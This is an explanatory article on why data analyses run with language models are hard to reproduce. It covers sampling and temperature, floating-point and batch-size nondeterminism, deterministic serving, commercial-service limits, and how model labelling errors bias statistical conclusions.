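# Why pattern discovery with language models is hard to reproduce, and how findings are checked

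## What it means to reproduce an analysis done by a language model

Scientists, public agencies and companies now use language models to analyse data. A hospital, for instance, can give a model several thousand incident reports, ask in plain English what patterns there are in patient falls, and receive a written answer with figures and charts. If the hospital submits the same request again, the answer may differ in its wording, numbers or conclusion. Anyone who wants to rely on such an analysis has to decide what should stay the same when it is repeated, and which findings depend on that consistency.

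### Language models, tokens and agents

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It works in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder may pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. A setting called temperature controls how often the decoder departs from the most probable token.

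An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, running code and reading the results before it answers. Hydari and Iqbal write one round of the loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state, S, consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools, and the files and databases around the agent. From S the model produces a sequence of tokens, Y. The surrounding software interprets Y as an action, A, such as a command to run a few lines of Python. The computer carries out A and returns an observation, O, such as a table or an error message. All of this goes into the new state, S′. A difference of one token in an early round can change a column name in a query and return a different table, so that all later rounds start from a different state. A run is one complete execution, from prompt to final answer.

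Models take part in data analysis in three ways. A researcher can put the data straight into the prompt and ask for an answer, in which case the model predicts any count or average as text and no separate program calculates it. The model can also label items, for example by marking each incident report as a fall or something else, and the researcher then analyses the labels with ordinary statistics. Finally, the model can write code, which a computer runs on the data. Agents often mix all three within a run. When the data goes straight into the prompt, a sceptical colleague has only the answer to examine. Labelling leaves a table they can compare with the original reports, and coding leaves a program they can inspect and run.

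### Reproducibility and replicability

Different sciences use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite ways. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of the Association for Computing Machinery, which in 2016 used "replicability" for work that reuses the original author's data and code, and "reproducibility" for work that builds its own. Computational scientists, economists and clinical researchers mostly do the reverse, and the report follows their usage. It defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data with the same computational steps, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data.

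Reproducibility is the weaker achievement because, as the National Academies point out, a second researcher who runs code containing a mistake will get results that are consistent but wrong. It is also awkward to apply to a language model, because "the same methods" can mean two things. The method can be giving a particular prompt to a particular model, in which case two runs can follow the same method and give different answers. It can also be the code that the model wrote in the first run, which a colleague can run again and probably get the same figures. A published claim that an AI analysis is reproducible means little until the authors explain which of the two they tested.

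Results can be "consistent" in different senses. For ordinary computations, the National Academies distinguish results that are identical to the last bit from results that fall within an accepted range. For language models, it is useful to distinguish between runs that produce identical text, identical numbers, or the same conclusion. Identical text is the strictest standard and seldom matters to a scientist. Identical numbers matter when other people will build on them. For a decision, such as whether to change the hospital's night shifts, the same conclusion may be enough. Two runs can produce the same numbers but different conclusions, since one output may describe a 4 per cent rise as notable and the other as unimportant.

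Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found that repeated runs of an analysis can support the same conclusion with different numbers. They gave six models twelve years of records on public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and asked for code that would identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each department, and fit a regression line relating the reappointment rate to the number of appointments. They used two styles of prompt and four temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 480 attempts. The estimated slopes varied in size and even in sign, but most t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, where values beyond about ±2 conventionally count as significant) were near zero. Most runs therefore supported the conclusion that there was no significant relationship, while a few gave t-statistics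 large enough to support the opposite conclusion. This was one task on one dataset, and the runs could easily agree on "no significant relationship" because many different slopes are compatible with it. Agreement would probably have been worse for a result close to the significance threshold.

### A saved script and a fresh search

A conventional data analysis produces a script, a file of instructions that records every step from cleaning the raw data and choosing variables to modeling and testing. In principle, anyone with the data can run the script again, but in practice these attempts often fail. Among the attempts that the National Academies collected, Chang and Li reproduced half of 67 economics papers, and only 8 of the first 116 articles whose analyses a university reran for the *American Journal of Political Science* were reproduced correctly on the first try. Missing data and outdated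 software cause many of these failures, and better archiving can fix these problems.

A search that a model conducts afresh has no such file. The prompt sets the question but not the steps, so the model chooses the steps anew in each run. Hydari and Iqbal note that the output would be fully determined if one could hold constant the model's internal parameters, the exact text it received, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical details of the hardware. Customers of a commercial AI service control few of these, and they can't freeze a live database. Economists already know this problem from large administrative databases that grow constantly, where the same query returns different data a month later. According to the National Academies, reproducibility is impossible in that situation, but replicability is still possible.

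An agent may explore the data for fifty rounds and then write a clean script, which the researcher saves. The final calculation is then reproducible, even though the exploration that led to it is not. The script doesn't include the comparisons that the agent tried and abandoned. The National Academies recommend that researchers publish intermediate results for steps that cannot, in principle, be reproduced. For an agent, this would mean publishing the full log of its commands and their outputs. A colleague can follow and check such a log, although running the agent again will produce a different one.

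### Discovery and justification

Long before language models, philosophers of science considered a version of the question of whether it matters that nobody can repeat the search. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, distinguished how a mathematician finds a theorem from how the mathematician presents it to the public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and held that the theory of knowledge is concerned only with the second. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argued that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is testable or survives its tests. On this view, a hypothesis may come from a dream, and the scientist doesn't need to repeat the dream to justify it.

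Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applied the distinction to AI, using an example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric properties of knots were connected with an algebraic one called the signature. They trained a neural network (not a language model) to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They found that three geometric quantities contributed most to the predictions and used these to formulate a conjecture. The network gave them a reason to investigate those quantities, but it plays no part in the proof.

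The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* surveys later philosophers' objections to the distinction. Norwood Hanson argued that discovery follows a pattern of reasoning, from a surprising observation to the type of hypothesis that would explain it. Thomas Kuhn described discovery as a drawn-out process; oxygen, for example, was discovered between 1774 and 1777, but not at any single moment. Larry Laudan added a context of pursuit, in which scientists judge whether an idea deserves further work before anyone tests it rigorously. These objections seriously weaken the view of discovery as an inexplicable flash of insight, but they matter much less here, because the critics the encyclopedia discusses also accept that no procedure for arriving at a hypothesis guarantees that it is correct. The part of the distinction that survives is close to what the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene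 considers its central use, which is to separate a description of what people did from a judgement of whether the result is warranted (reported in Aufrecht, 2018, *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*).

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects to Duede on the more practical ground that scientists do not test every output of an AI system separately. AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, sometimes predicts a compact structure for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Researchers still use its predictions because the program gives each region a confidence score, and its developers checked those scores against proteins outside the training data. The reliability of the process is therefore part of the justification for trusting a prediction. The objection is sound, especially for one kind of claim.

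### "This pattern exists" and "there are no other such patterns"

Suppose an agent goes through the hospital's records and reports that falls are more frequent in the hour after a shift change. Anyone with the records can check this by comparing the rate of falls in that hour with the rate in the other hours. How the agent found the pattern doesn't affect the result, and a second run that fails to mention the pattern doesn't refute it. A colleague can therefore check a claim that a pattern exists without repeating the search.

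The count shows that the pattern is in these records, but only new data can show whether it holds next year or in another hospital. An agent that has tried two hundred comparisons will also find some striking patterns by luck. The count will confirm that these are in the data, but their statistical significance depends on how many comparisons the agent tried. Testing them on new data also settles whether they were luck.

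The report might also claim that there are no other such patterns. According to Popper, a single observed case verifies a "there is" statement. One counterexample refutes a "there is not" statement, but no number of confirming cases can verify it, because nobody can search the whole world. Popper allowed an exception for finite classes, whose members one can in principle check one by one. A dataset is finite, so checking everything in it might seem enough to verify that there are no other patterns.

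An exhaustive check is sometimes possible for records. For example, a short program can establish that no report in the file contains the word "wheelchair". But there are far more possible patterns than records. A table with 40 yes-or-no facts about each patient has 780 pairs of facts that might be related. If a relation may also hold only within a subgroup defined by one further fact, such as patients over 80, there are 60,060 possibilities. If any combination of the remaining 38 facts may define the subgroup, there are 780 × 3³⁸, or about 10²¹, because each of those facts can be yes, no or left open. An exhaustive check is therefore feasible only when someone has first defined a narrow class of patterns, which a request to "find anything interesting" does not do.

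What supports a completeness claim in the ordinary case is therefore the quality of the search, above all its sensitivity, meaning the probability that it reports a pattern that is really there. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a further pattern exists, let s be the sensitivity, and assume that the search never invents a pattern. After a search that reports nothing more, the probability that one exists anyway is

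q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

If q is one half and a search with 90 per cent sensitivity finds nothing, the probability that the pattern exists falls to about 9 per cent. If the sensitivity is 30 per cent, it falls only to about 41 per cent. The written reports may be identical, because a missed pattern leaves no sign in the output. A reader who does not know the sensitivity therefore cannot tell how strongly the result counts against the pattern. Duede's defence fails here because the only evidence for the claim is the process that produced it.

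Completeness claims are also more common than they look. Phrases like "the main causes were", "the only department affected" and "we found no evidence of" imply that the search would have found any alternatives that existed.

### Where variation enters a request

The agent turns the hospital's request into a report in several stages, and its choices at each stage can differ between runs. It first retrieves the relevant records from the hospital's system. In one run it may search only for "fall", while in another it also searches for "slipped" and "found on floor", so the two runs analyse different sets of records. Even the same search can return different records if staff have added or corrected some in the meantime.

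Next the model labels the reports, perhaps by cause, such as staffing, equipment or the patient's condition. Many reports clearly fit one label, but a report that mentions both a wet floor and an unanswered call bell could fit more than one, and a second run may label it differently. Anyone who later checks the finding about shift changes needs to know whether the counts come from the hospital's own entries or from the model's labels, because recounting doubtful labels repeats any errors in them.

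The agent then has to choose how to analyze the data, including how long a "shift change" lasts, what to do with reports that lack a time, and whether to count falls per patient or per day. Cui and Alexander found that much of the variation in their experiment arose in routine steps like these. Some models left out files or read the years differently. The order of tied records changed which one counted as a person's first appointment, and missing department names changed which observations entered the regression. Human analysts with the same data differ in similar ways.

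Finally, the model summarizes its tables in a few paragraphs. It may mention three of a dozen comparisons in one run and five in the next. A reader can check the ones it mentions against the tables, but has to read through the tables to notice an omission, or through the original records if the loss happened during retrieval. Some of these differences become negligible in later stages, as when a broader search adds four reports to four thousand. Others grow, because each stage works from the output of the previous one.

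## Why the same prompt can produce different text

Every stage of the hospital's request, from retrieving the reports to writing the summary, depends on a model that produces text one token at a time. The decoder normally chooses each token partly at random, though users can sometimes turn this randomness off. Even then, the text can vary because of how computers round numbers and because companies change the models they sell.

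### How the decoder picks a token

Suppose a model has written "Falls were most frequent in the" and has to continue. The scores it gives to the candidate tokens may be any positive or negative numbers, and a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

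Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "night" with a score of 2.0 and "evening" with 1.9. At T = 1, exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.9) about 6.69, so the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475. At T = 0.1, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 20 and 19, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The lower temperature favours "night", but "evening" still appears in more than a quarter of runs because the scores are so close. If the scores were 2.0 and 1.0, the weaker token would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at the same temperature.

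The decoder then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Hydari and Iqbal describe the probabilities as adjoining segments of a line, and the decoder selects the token whose segment contains the number. At T = 1, a draw of 0.31 gives "night" and a draw of 0.60 gives "evening". The numbers come from an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and exactly the same probabilities therefore pick the same tokens. Some commercial services accept a seed but may only try to reproduce the output, without guaranteeing it, because the systems behind the service can change.

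Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This prevents bizarre choices, but at the usual settings it would keep both "night" and "evening" when they are almost equally likely, so either could still be drawn.

For most tokens, one option is clearly the most likely. The end of a long word, for example, is usually easy to predict from its beginning. But an answer contains many tokens, so even a small chance of a different choice at each one can make a difference likely somewhere in the text. If a run takes the usual option with probability 0.98 at each of 50 independent choices, it takes all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If each choice has only two options, two runs will agree on all 50 about 14 per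 cent of the time. With 500 choices, a run takes the usual option throughout only about once in 24,000 attempts. In a real model the choices are not independent, because after the first difference the two runs continue from different texts.

Often the difference is only one of wording, but in an agent's database query it can change the data that all later steps use.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

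The softmax formula does not work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software that accepts this setting usually skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a procedure called greedy decoding. The same prompt often still produces different text, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers.

The variation starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. If a machine that keeps three digits starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004 and rounds to 1000. Adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

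Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all close to zero. A language model computes each score from many long sums, so a different order of addition can shift the score slightly. If "night" and "evening" have nearly equal scores, the shift can reverse their ranking, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

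Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The standard routines that models use to generate text add up the results in an order that does not depend on which calculation finishes first. When Horace He had a GPU multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. He's test showed that a common explanation for why the order changes between runs, that GPUs add up results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong.

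To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from different customers in batches, and the size of these batches varies. With a large batch, it can give each core of the chip whole sums to work on. With a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces and adds the partial totals at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change how the result is rounded. A routine is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the size of the batch. Most standard routines lack this property. No information passes from one customer's text to another's, but a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer controls only one of those requests.

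To measure the effect, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model then continued from different words.

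He then rewrote the model's three operations that involve long sums so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, because its sums grow with the text and the software has to split them to stay fast. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces based on the load, and might split 1,000 items into four pieces of 250. He fixed the size of the pieces at 256 instead, so 1,000 items always make three full pieces and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

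The fix made the server slower. On a single GPU with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines. An improved attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than with ordinary software. Thinking Machines had not made a serious effort to optimize the code.

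### How large the effect of rounding is

The Feynman test covers one prompt on one system. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rounding also changes how many questions a model gets right. It runs four models with greedy decoding on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using 12 hardware and batch configurations in each of three number formats. The configurations combine two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. BF16, a common format, uses 16 bits and keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, so it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. FP16 keeps 10 such digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

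The largest differences came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. With so few problems, a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of the answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. Rounding had much less effect on the overall MATH500 score, which had a standard deviation of about 1 point in BF16.

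Yuan and colleagues also give the next-word probabilities at a point where two answers began to differ. In one configuration, "know" was more likely than "have", at 49.75 per cent to 43.91. In the other, "have" was very slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Such close probabilities occur many times in the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model generates. The two models that do not reason at length varied less in accuracy on the competition problems, by under 2 points in BF16.

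Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when a model is given the same question repeatedly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei. They placed each of ten test questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other, randomly chosen questions and ran every setting 50 times. They compared probabilities only up to the first token at which any of the runs differed, so that the preceding text was the same in every run. Over the 50 runs, about 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and about 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The largest variations were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

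The softmax formula explains this. The underlying scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the same movement changes a probability more when it is near one half than when it is near 0 or 1. With two tokens at T = 1, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either one by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25d when p is one half, and only about 0.01d when p is 0.99. The amount of variation was similar across models from different companies, and across four models of different sizes from the same family. Fu and colleagues conclude that short answers, and answers in which each token has a probability near 1, are the least affected. For the hospital, a one-word label on an obvious fall should be quite stable, but the label on a report that fits two labels about equally well is more sensitive to small changes in the scores.

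Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with small batches, but Fu and colleagues saw more with large ones. Yuan and colleagues used several GPUs together, while Fu and colleagues used only one at a time. A user cannot rely on either result to choose a safe batch size.

It is less clear how much rounding matters when the decoder also draws at random. In principle, it could change the text even with a fixed seed. If the draw is 0.5245 and rounding moves the probability of "night" from 0.525 to 0.524, the decoder picks "evening" instead. Yuan and colleagues measured average accuracy over repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the averages across six configurations. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model on MATH500, the averages varied by 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32, which suggests that rounding contributed. On the competition problems, they varied more in BF16 than in FP32 with 16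 runs (1.7 and 1.2 points), but less with 64 runs (0.37 and 0.74). Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small number of problems. Rounding matters most to people who have tried to hold everything else constant. It probably adds little for someone who uses an ordinary temperature and no fixed seed, because the draws already differ from run to run.

### Servers that return the same text every time

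Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove most of this variation. The simplest method is to calculate in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues report that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. Fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers differed between configurations, since the extra precision makes reversals rare but still possible.

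Batch-invariant routines prevent this variation on a given system, and two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test in which SGLang answered the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying composition. It produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt in normal mode, but always one in deterministic mode.

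This mode slows down everyone on the server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduced SGLang's throughput by 24 to 36 per cent, depending on the workload. The reduction was greater when only a few users needed the mode. With 11 simultaneous requests, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, all of them had to go through the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415.

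LLM-42 avoids this by checking the text after generating it. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in a batch of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest and continues from there. Only requests that need deterministic output are checked. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second, within 3 per cent of the normal rate.

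LLM-42 is fast because mismatches are rare. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests of 512 tokens each, first one at a time and then in batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost never matched after the first difference. When every request needed deterministic output, the server recomputed at most 11 per cent of tokens, and LLM-42 was 6 per cent slower than SGLang's own deterministic mode in one of eight workloads.

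None of these methods guarantees the same text on a different computer. Thinking Machines notes that a routine that always returns the same value on one GPU may return a different value on another GPU or with a newer version of the software. Repeating a run therefore requires the same hardware and software as well as the same prompt. A deterministic server can also return the same wrong answer every time.

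### What customers of a commercial service cannot control

Most people who analyse data with the strongest models have no access to the server, and providers have recently removed some settings. Anthropic tells customers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. Reasoning is always on in these models, and customers can only choose one of five effort levels, which govern how deeply the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists five effort levels. Cui and Alexander could not run their 480 attempts, which compared four temperatures, on a model that rejects the temperature setting.

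Models differ in which settings they accept and in their defaults. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from an older model that accepts only a temperature of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none", which is also its default. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to "high", so two analysts with different models who leave the effort setting alone may be using very different amounts of reasoning.

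A rejected setting produces an error, but an ignored one may go unnoticed. OpenRouter is a company that passes customers' requests on to many models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says it will ignore any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet. A researcher could request temperature zero, receive normal answers and report in good faith that the whole study ran at temperature zero.

Fu and colleagues suggest that users could estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run. This would take little computation, but it requires a service that reveals the probabilities. According to an error message in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they are not available with reasoning models, where the check is most needed.

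The model may also receive text that the user did not type, such as the hidden system instructions and stored memories that Hydari and Iqbal mention. In a chat application, the company can change its instructions at any time, and two colleagues may have different memories stored in their accounts, so the model can receive different texts even when the prompts they type are identical. A researcher who sends requests through the provider's programming interface writes more of the input and can save it.

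The model behind a name can change as well. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". A provider can point such an alias at a newer model without customers changing their programs. Some names, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", include a date that identifies a particular version, but the default version of GPT-6 Astra has no date in its name. Even under a fixed name, a provider can change the hardware, number format or serving software.

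Such changes are hard to detect from the outside. A single different answer does not show that the model changed, since the Feynman prompt produced 80 different texts from an unchanged model. To detect an update, a customer would need to have run a fixed set of prompts many times before it, then run them again afterward and compare how often each answer occurs.

Providers may also decline some requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers, which are separate checks that can refuse a request. The service marks the result as a refusal but reports that the request succeeded technically. If the hospital's program checks only for technical errors, it may store refusals as blank labels among the four thousand reports. Anthropic also offers a credit towards the cost of retrying on another model. If the hospital retries refused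 requests this way, two models will have labelled the reports.

Eventually the provider retires the model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists 16 April 2026 as the model's launch date on Amazon's service and says Amazon will keep it for at least a year. Peer review can take up much of that time, so the model used in a journal article may no longer be available when people read it.

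A model can also become unavailable without notice. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were released on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably these two, and they did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case. A researcher who ran an analysis on one of them on 10 June could not have repeated it during those 19 days, however well they had documented it. With an open model, a researcher can keep a copy of the model file and continue to use it whatever the provider later decides.

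### What to record about the model and its settings

Researchers cannot prevent most of these changes, but they can record enough to tell what differed between two runs. An agent's full log is especially useful because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full identifier, with its date if it has one; the provider and any intermediary; date and time of each run | An alias may later lead to a different model |
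| Input | The complete text sent, including system instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and files | The visible prompt may be only part of it |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, effort level and length limit, and whether the service accepted, rejected or ignored each one | Defaults differ, and an intermediary may drop a setting |
| Output | Every raw response, with refusals, retries and the model that answered | Blank or mixed labels can otherwise pass unnoticed |
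| Agent's steps | Each command, its result, and any failed check or retry | One early difference can redirect the rest of the run |
| Own server | A checksum of the model file, number format, type and number of GPUs, batch size, software version and whether deterministic mode was on | Each of these can change the text |

Researchers who use a commercial service cannot fill in the last row and should say so. For any unavailable setting, "not adjustable" is more useful than a blank, because a reader may assume that the researcher forgot to report it.

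The number of runs should also be recorded. When the decoder samples at random, Yuan and colleagues advise running the model several times and reporting the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single run with greedy decoding, they recommend the FP32 number format. An analyst who has only a commercial reasoning model can run it several times but usually can't choose the number format.

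## When the model labels the data

The hospital's findings about falls may rest on labels that a model assigned to incident reports. Researchers also use models to label news articles, survey answers and company filings. They write a prompt containing a codebook, a set of rules that defines each category. A program sends the model the prompt with one text at a time and stores each answer in a table. The researchers then treat the labels as data, for example to test whether a category is more common in one group than in another. The usual statistical tests assume that every label is correct.

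In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that either measure how well language models label text or advise on using them to do so. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Only four of the 93 mentioned that wrong labels could lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis.

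### How wrong labels change a comparison

Suppose the hospital asks whether staffing problems cause a larger share of falls at night than by day. For labels, sensitivity is the share of falls with a staffing cause that the model labels "staffing". Specificity is the share of all other falls that it correctly labels as something else. If the true share of staffing falls is p, the share that receives the label is

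observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts real cases and the second counts false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.90, and true shares of 30 per cent by day and 40 per cent at night, the model labels 32.5 per cent of daytime falls and 40 per cent of night-time falls as staffing. A true difference of 10 percentage points therefore appears as 7.5. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. With 200 falls in each group, correct labels would typically give a difference of 2.1 standard errors, which is conventionally significant. The model's labels would give about 1.6, and the hospital would probably conclude there was no clear difference.

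Error rates that differ between groups can produce a difference where none exists. Night staff might often mention that the ward was short of people, even when a patient slipped for another reason, and the model might label short staffing as the cause. Suppose the true share is 30 per cent both day and night, but specificity is 0.90 by day and 0.85 at night. The observed shares are then 32.5 and 36 per cent, a false difference of 3.5 points. If the true share by day were 32 per cent, the observed share would still be 2 points higher at night, and the hospital would get the direction of the difference wrong.

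More data makes this problem worse, because the standard error shrinks as the dataset grows while the error in the labels stays the same. With 2,000 falls in each group, the false difference of 3.5 points is about 2.3 standard errors, and with 20,000 it is more than 7.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, a model might label every daytime fall correctly but wrongly add the staffing label to 10 per cent of night-time falls. If there are equal numbers of daytime and night-time falls, 95 per cent of all labels are correct, but the difference in staffing-related falls between night and day is off by 10 percentage points.

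### Random noise and systematic error

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* separates variation between runs with the same model and prompt from variation between prompts and between models. If the model assigns similar probabilities to two labels for a fall, its choice may change from run to run, which is random noise. If it treats every mention of a busy ward as a staffing cause, it will make that mistake in nearly every run, which is systematic error. Changing the model or rewording the prompt may produce a different systematic error.

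Noise that affects each text independently tends to cancel out in large datasets. Suppose that 10 per cent of the hospital's 4,000 reports are borderline and that the model in effect labels each of these by coin toss. With 2,000 reports in each group, the difference between night and day would typically move by about half a point from run to run, compared with a standard error of 1.5 points. A strong result would remain significant, but a difference of 3.1 points in one run could fall to 2.6 in the next and no longer be significant.

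Researchers disagree about how much this noise matters. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, studied finance and accounting tasks and found through simulation that statistical conclusions were robust to the noise. Combining three to five runs also made the labels much more consistent. Alex Kim, who works on the same kind of data, reports that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Both can be right, because the effect of the noise depends on how many texts are borderline and how close the result is to the significance threshold.

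Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, asked models to classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the answers affected regressions that used them. They name random sampling, rounding and unannounced model updates as causes of variation, and add that some models route text through different internal components. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. An unannounced update is more dangerous than random sampling because it can change many labels in the same direction at once.

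Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error. If a model labels a report correctly in 80 per cent of runs, a majority vote over three runs is correct about 90 per cent of the time, but the vote also raises an 80 per cent error rate to about 90 per cent. The labels become more consistent in both cases.

Rewording the prompt can expose some of the systematic error. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compares the labels a model gives when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and finds considerable variation on tasks that require interpretation. A researcher who tries only one wording would miss this variation, and could still get identical labels in every run.

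### Published studies with new labels

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) measured how much the choice of model affects published results. They took 14 political science studies from 2018 to 2025, had 15 models relabel the texts, producing more than 300 million labels, and repeated the original analyses. According to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a short note on the study, the new estimates differed from the originals in sign or significance in 37 per cent of cases. Some estimates ranged from strongly negative and significant to strongly positive and significant, depending only on which model labelled the texts.

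Random sampling can't explain this spread, because Yang and colleagues used deterministic settings and gave the models identical prompts. A researcher who used only one of the models could have repeated the labelling and obtained the same table without learning that another model would have reversed the result.

Yang and colleagues also compared the labels themselves using Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Alpha is useful for rare categories, where people can agree on most texts by chance. If two people each pick 5 per cent of texts at random, they agree on about 90.5 per cent of all texts, but their alpha is about zero. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, far below the commonly recommended 0.8, and from 0.16 to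 0.69 between pairs of models.

The 37 per cent measures disagreement with the original studies, and not all of it may come from errors by the models. The original labels, which came from human coders in some studies and older machine-learning programs in others, contain errors too. The figure still shows that the conclusion often depends on the choice of labeller.

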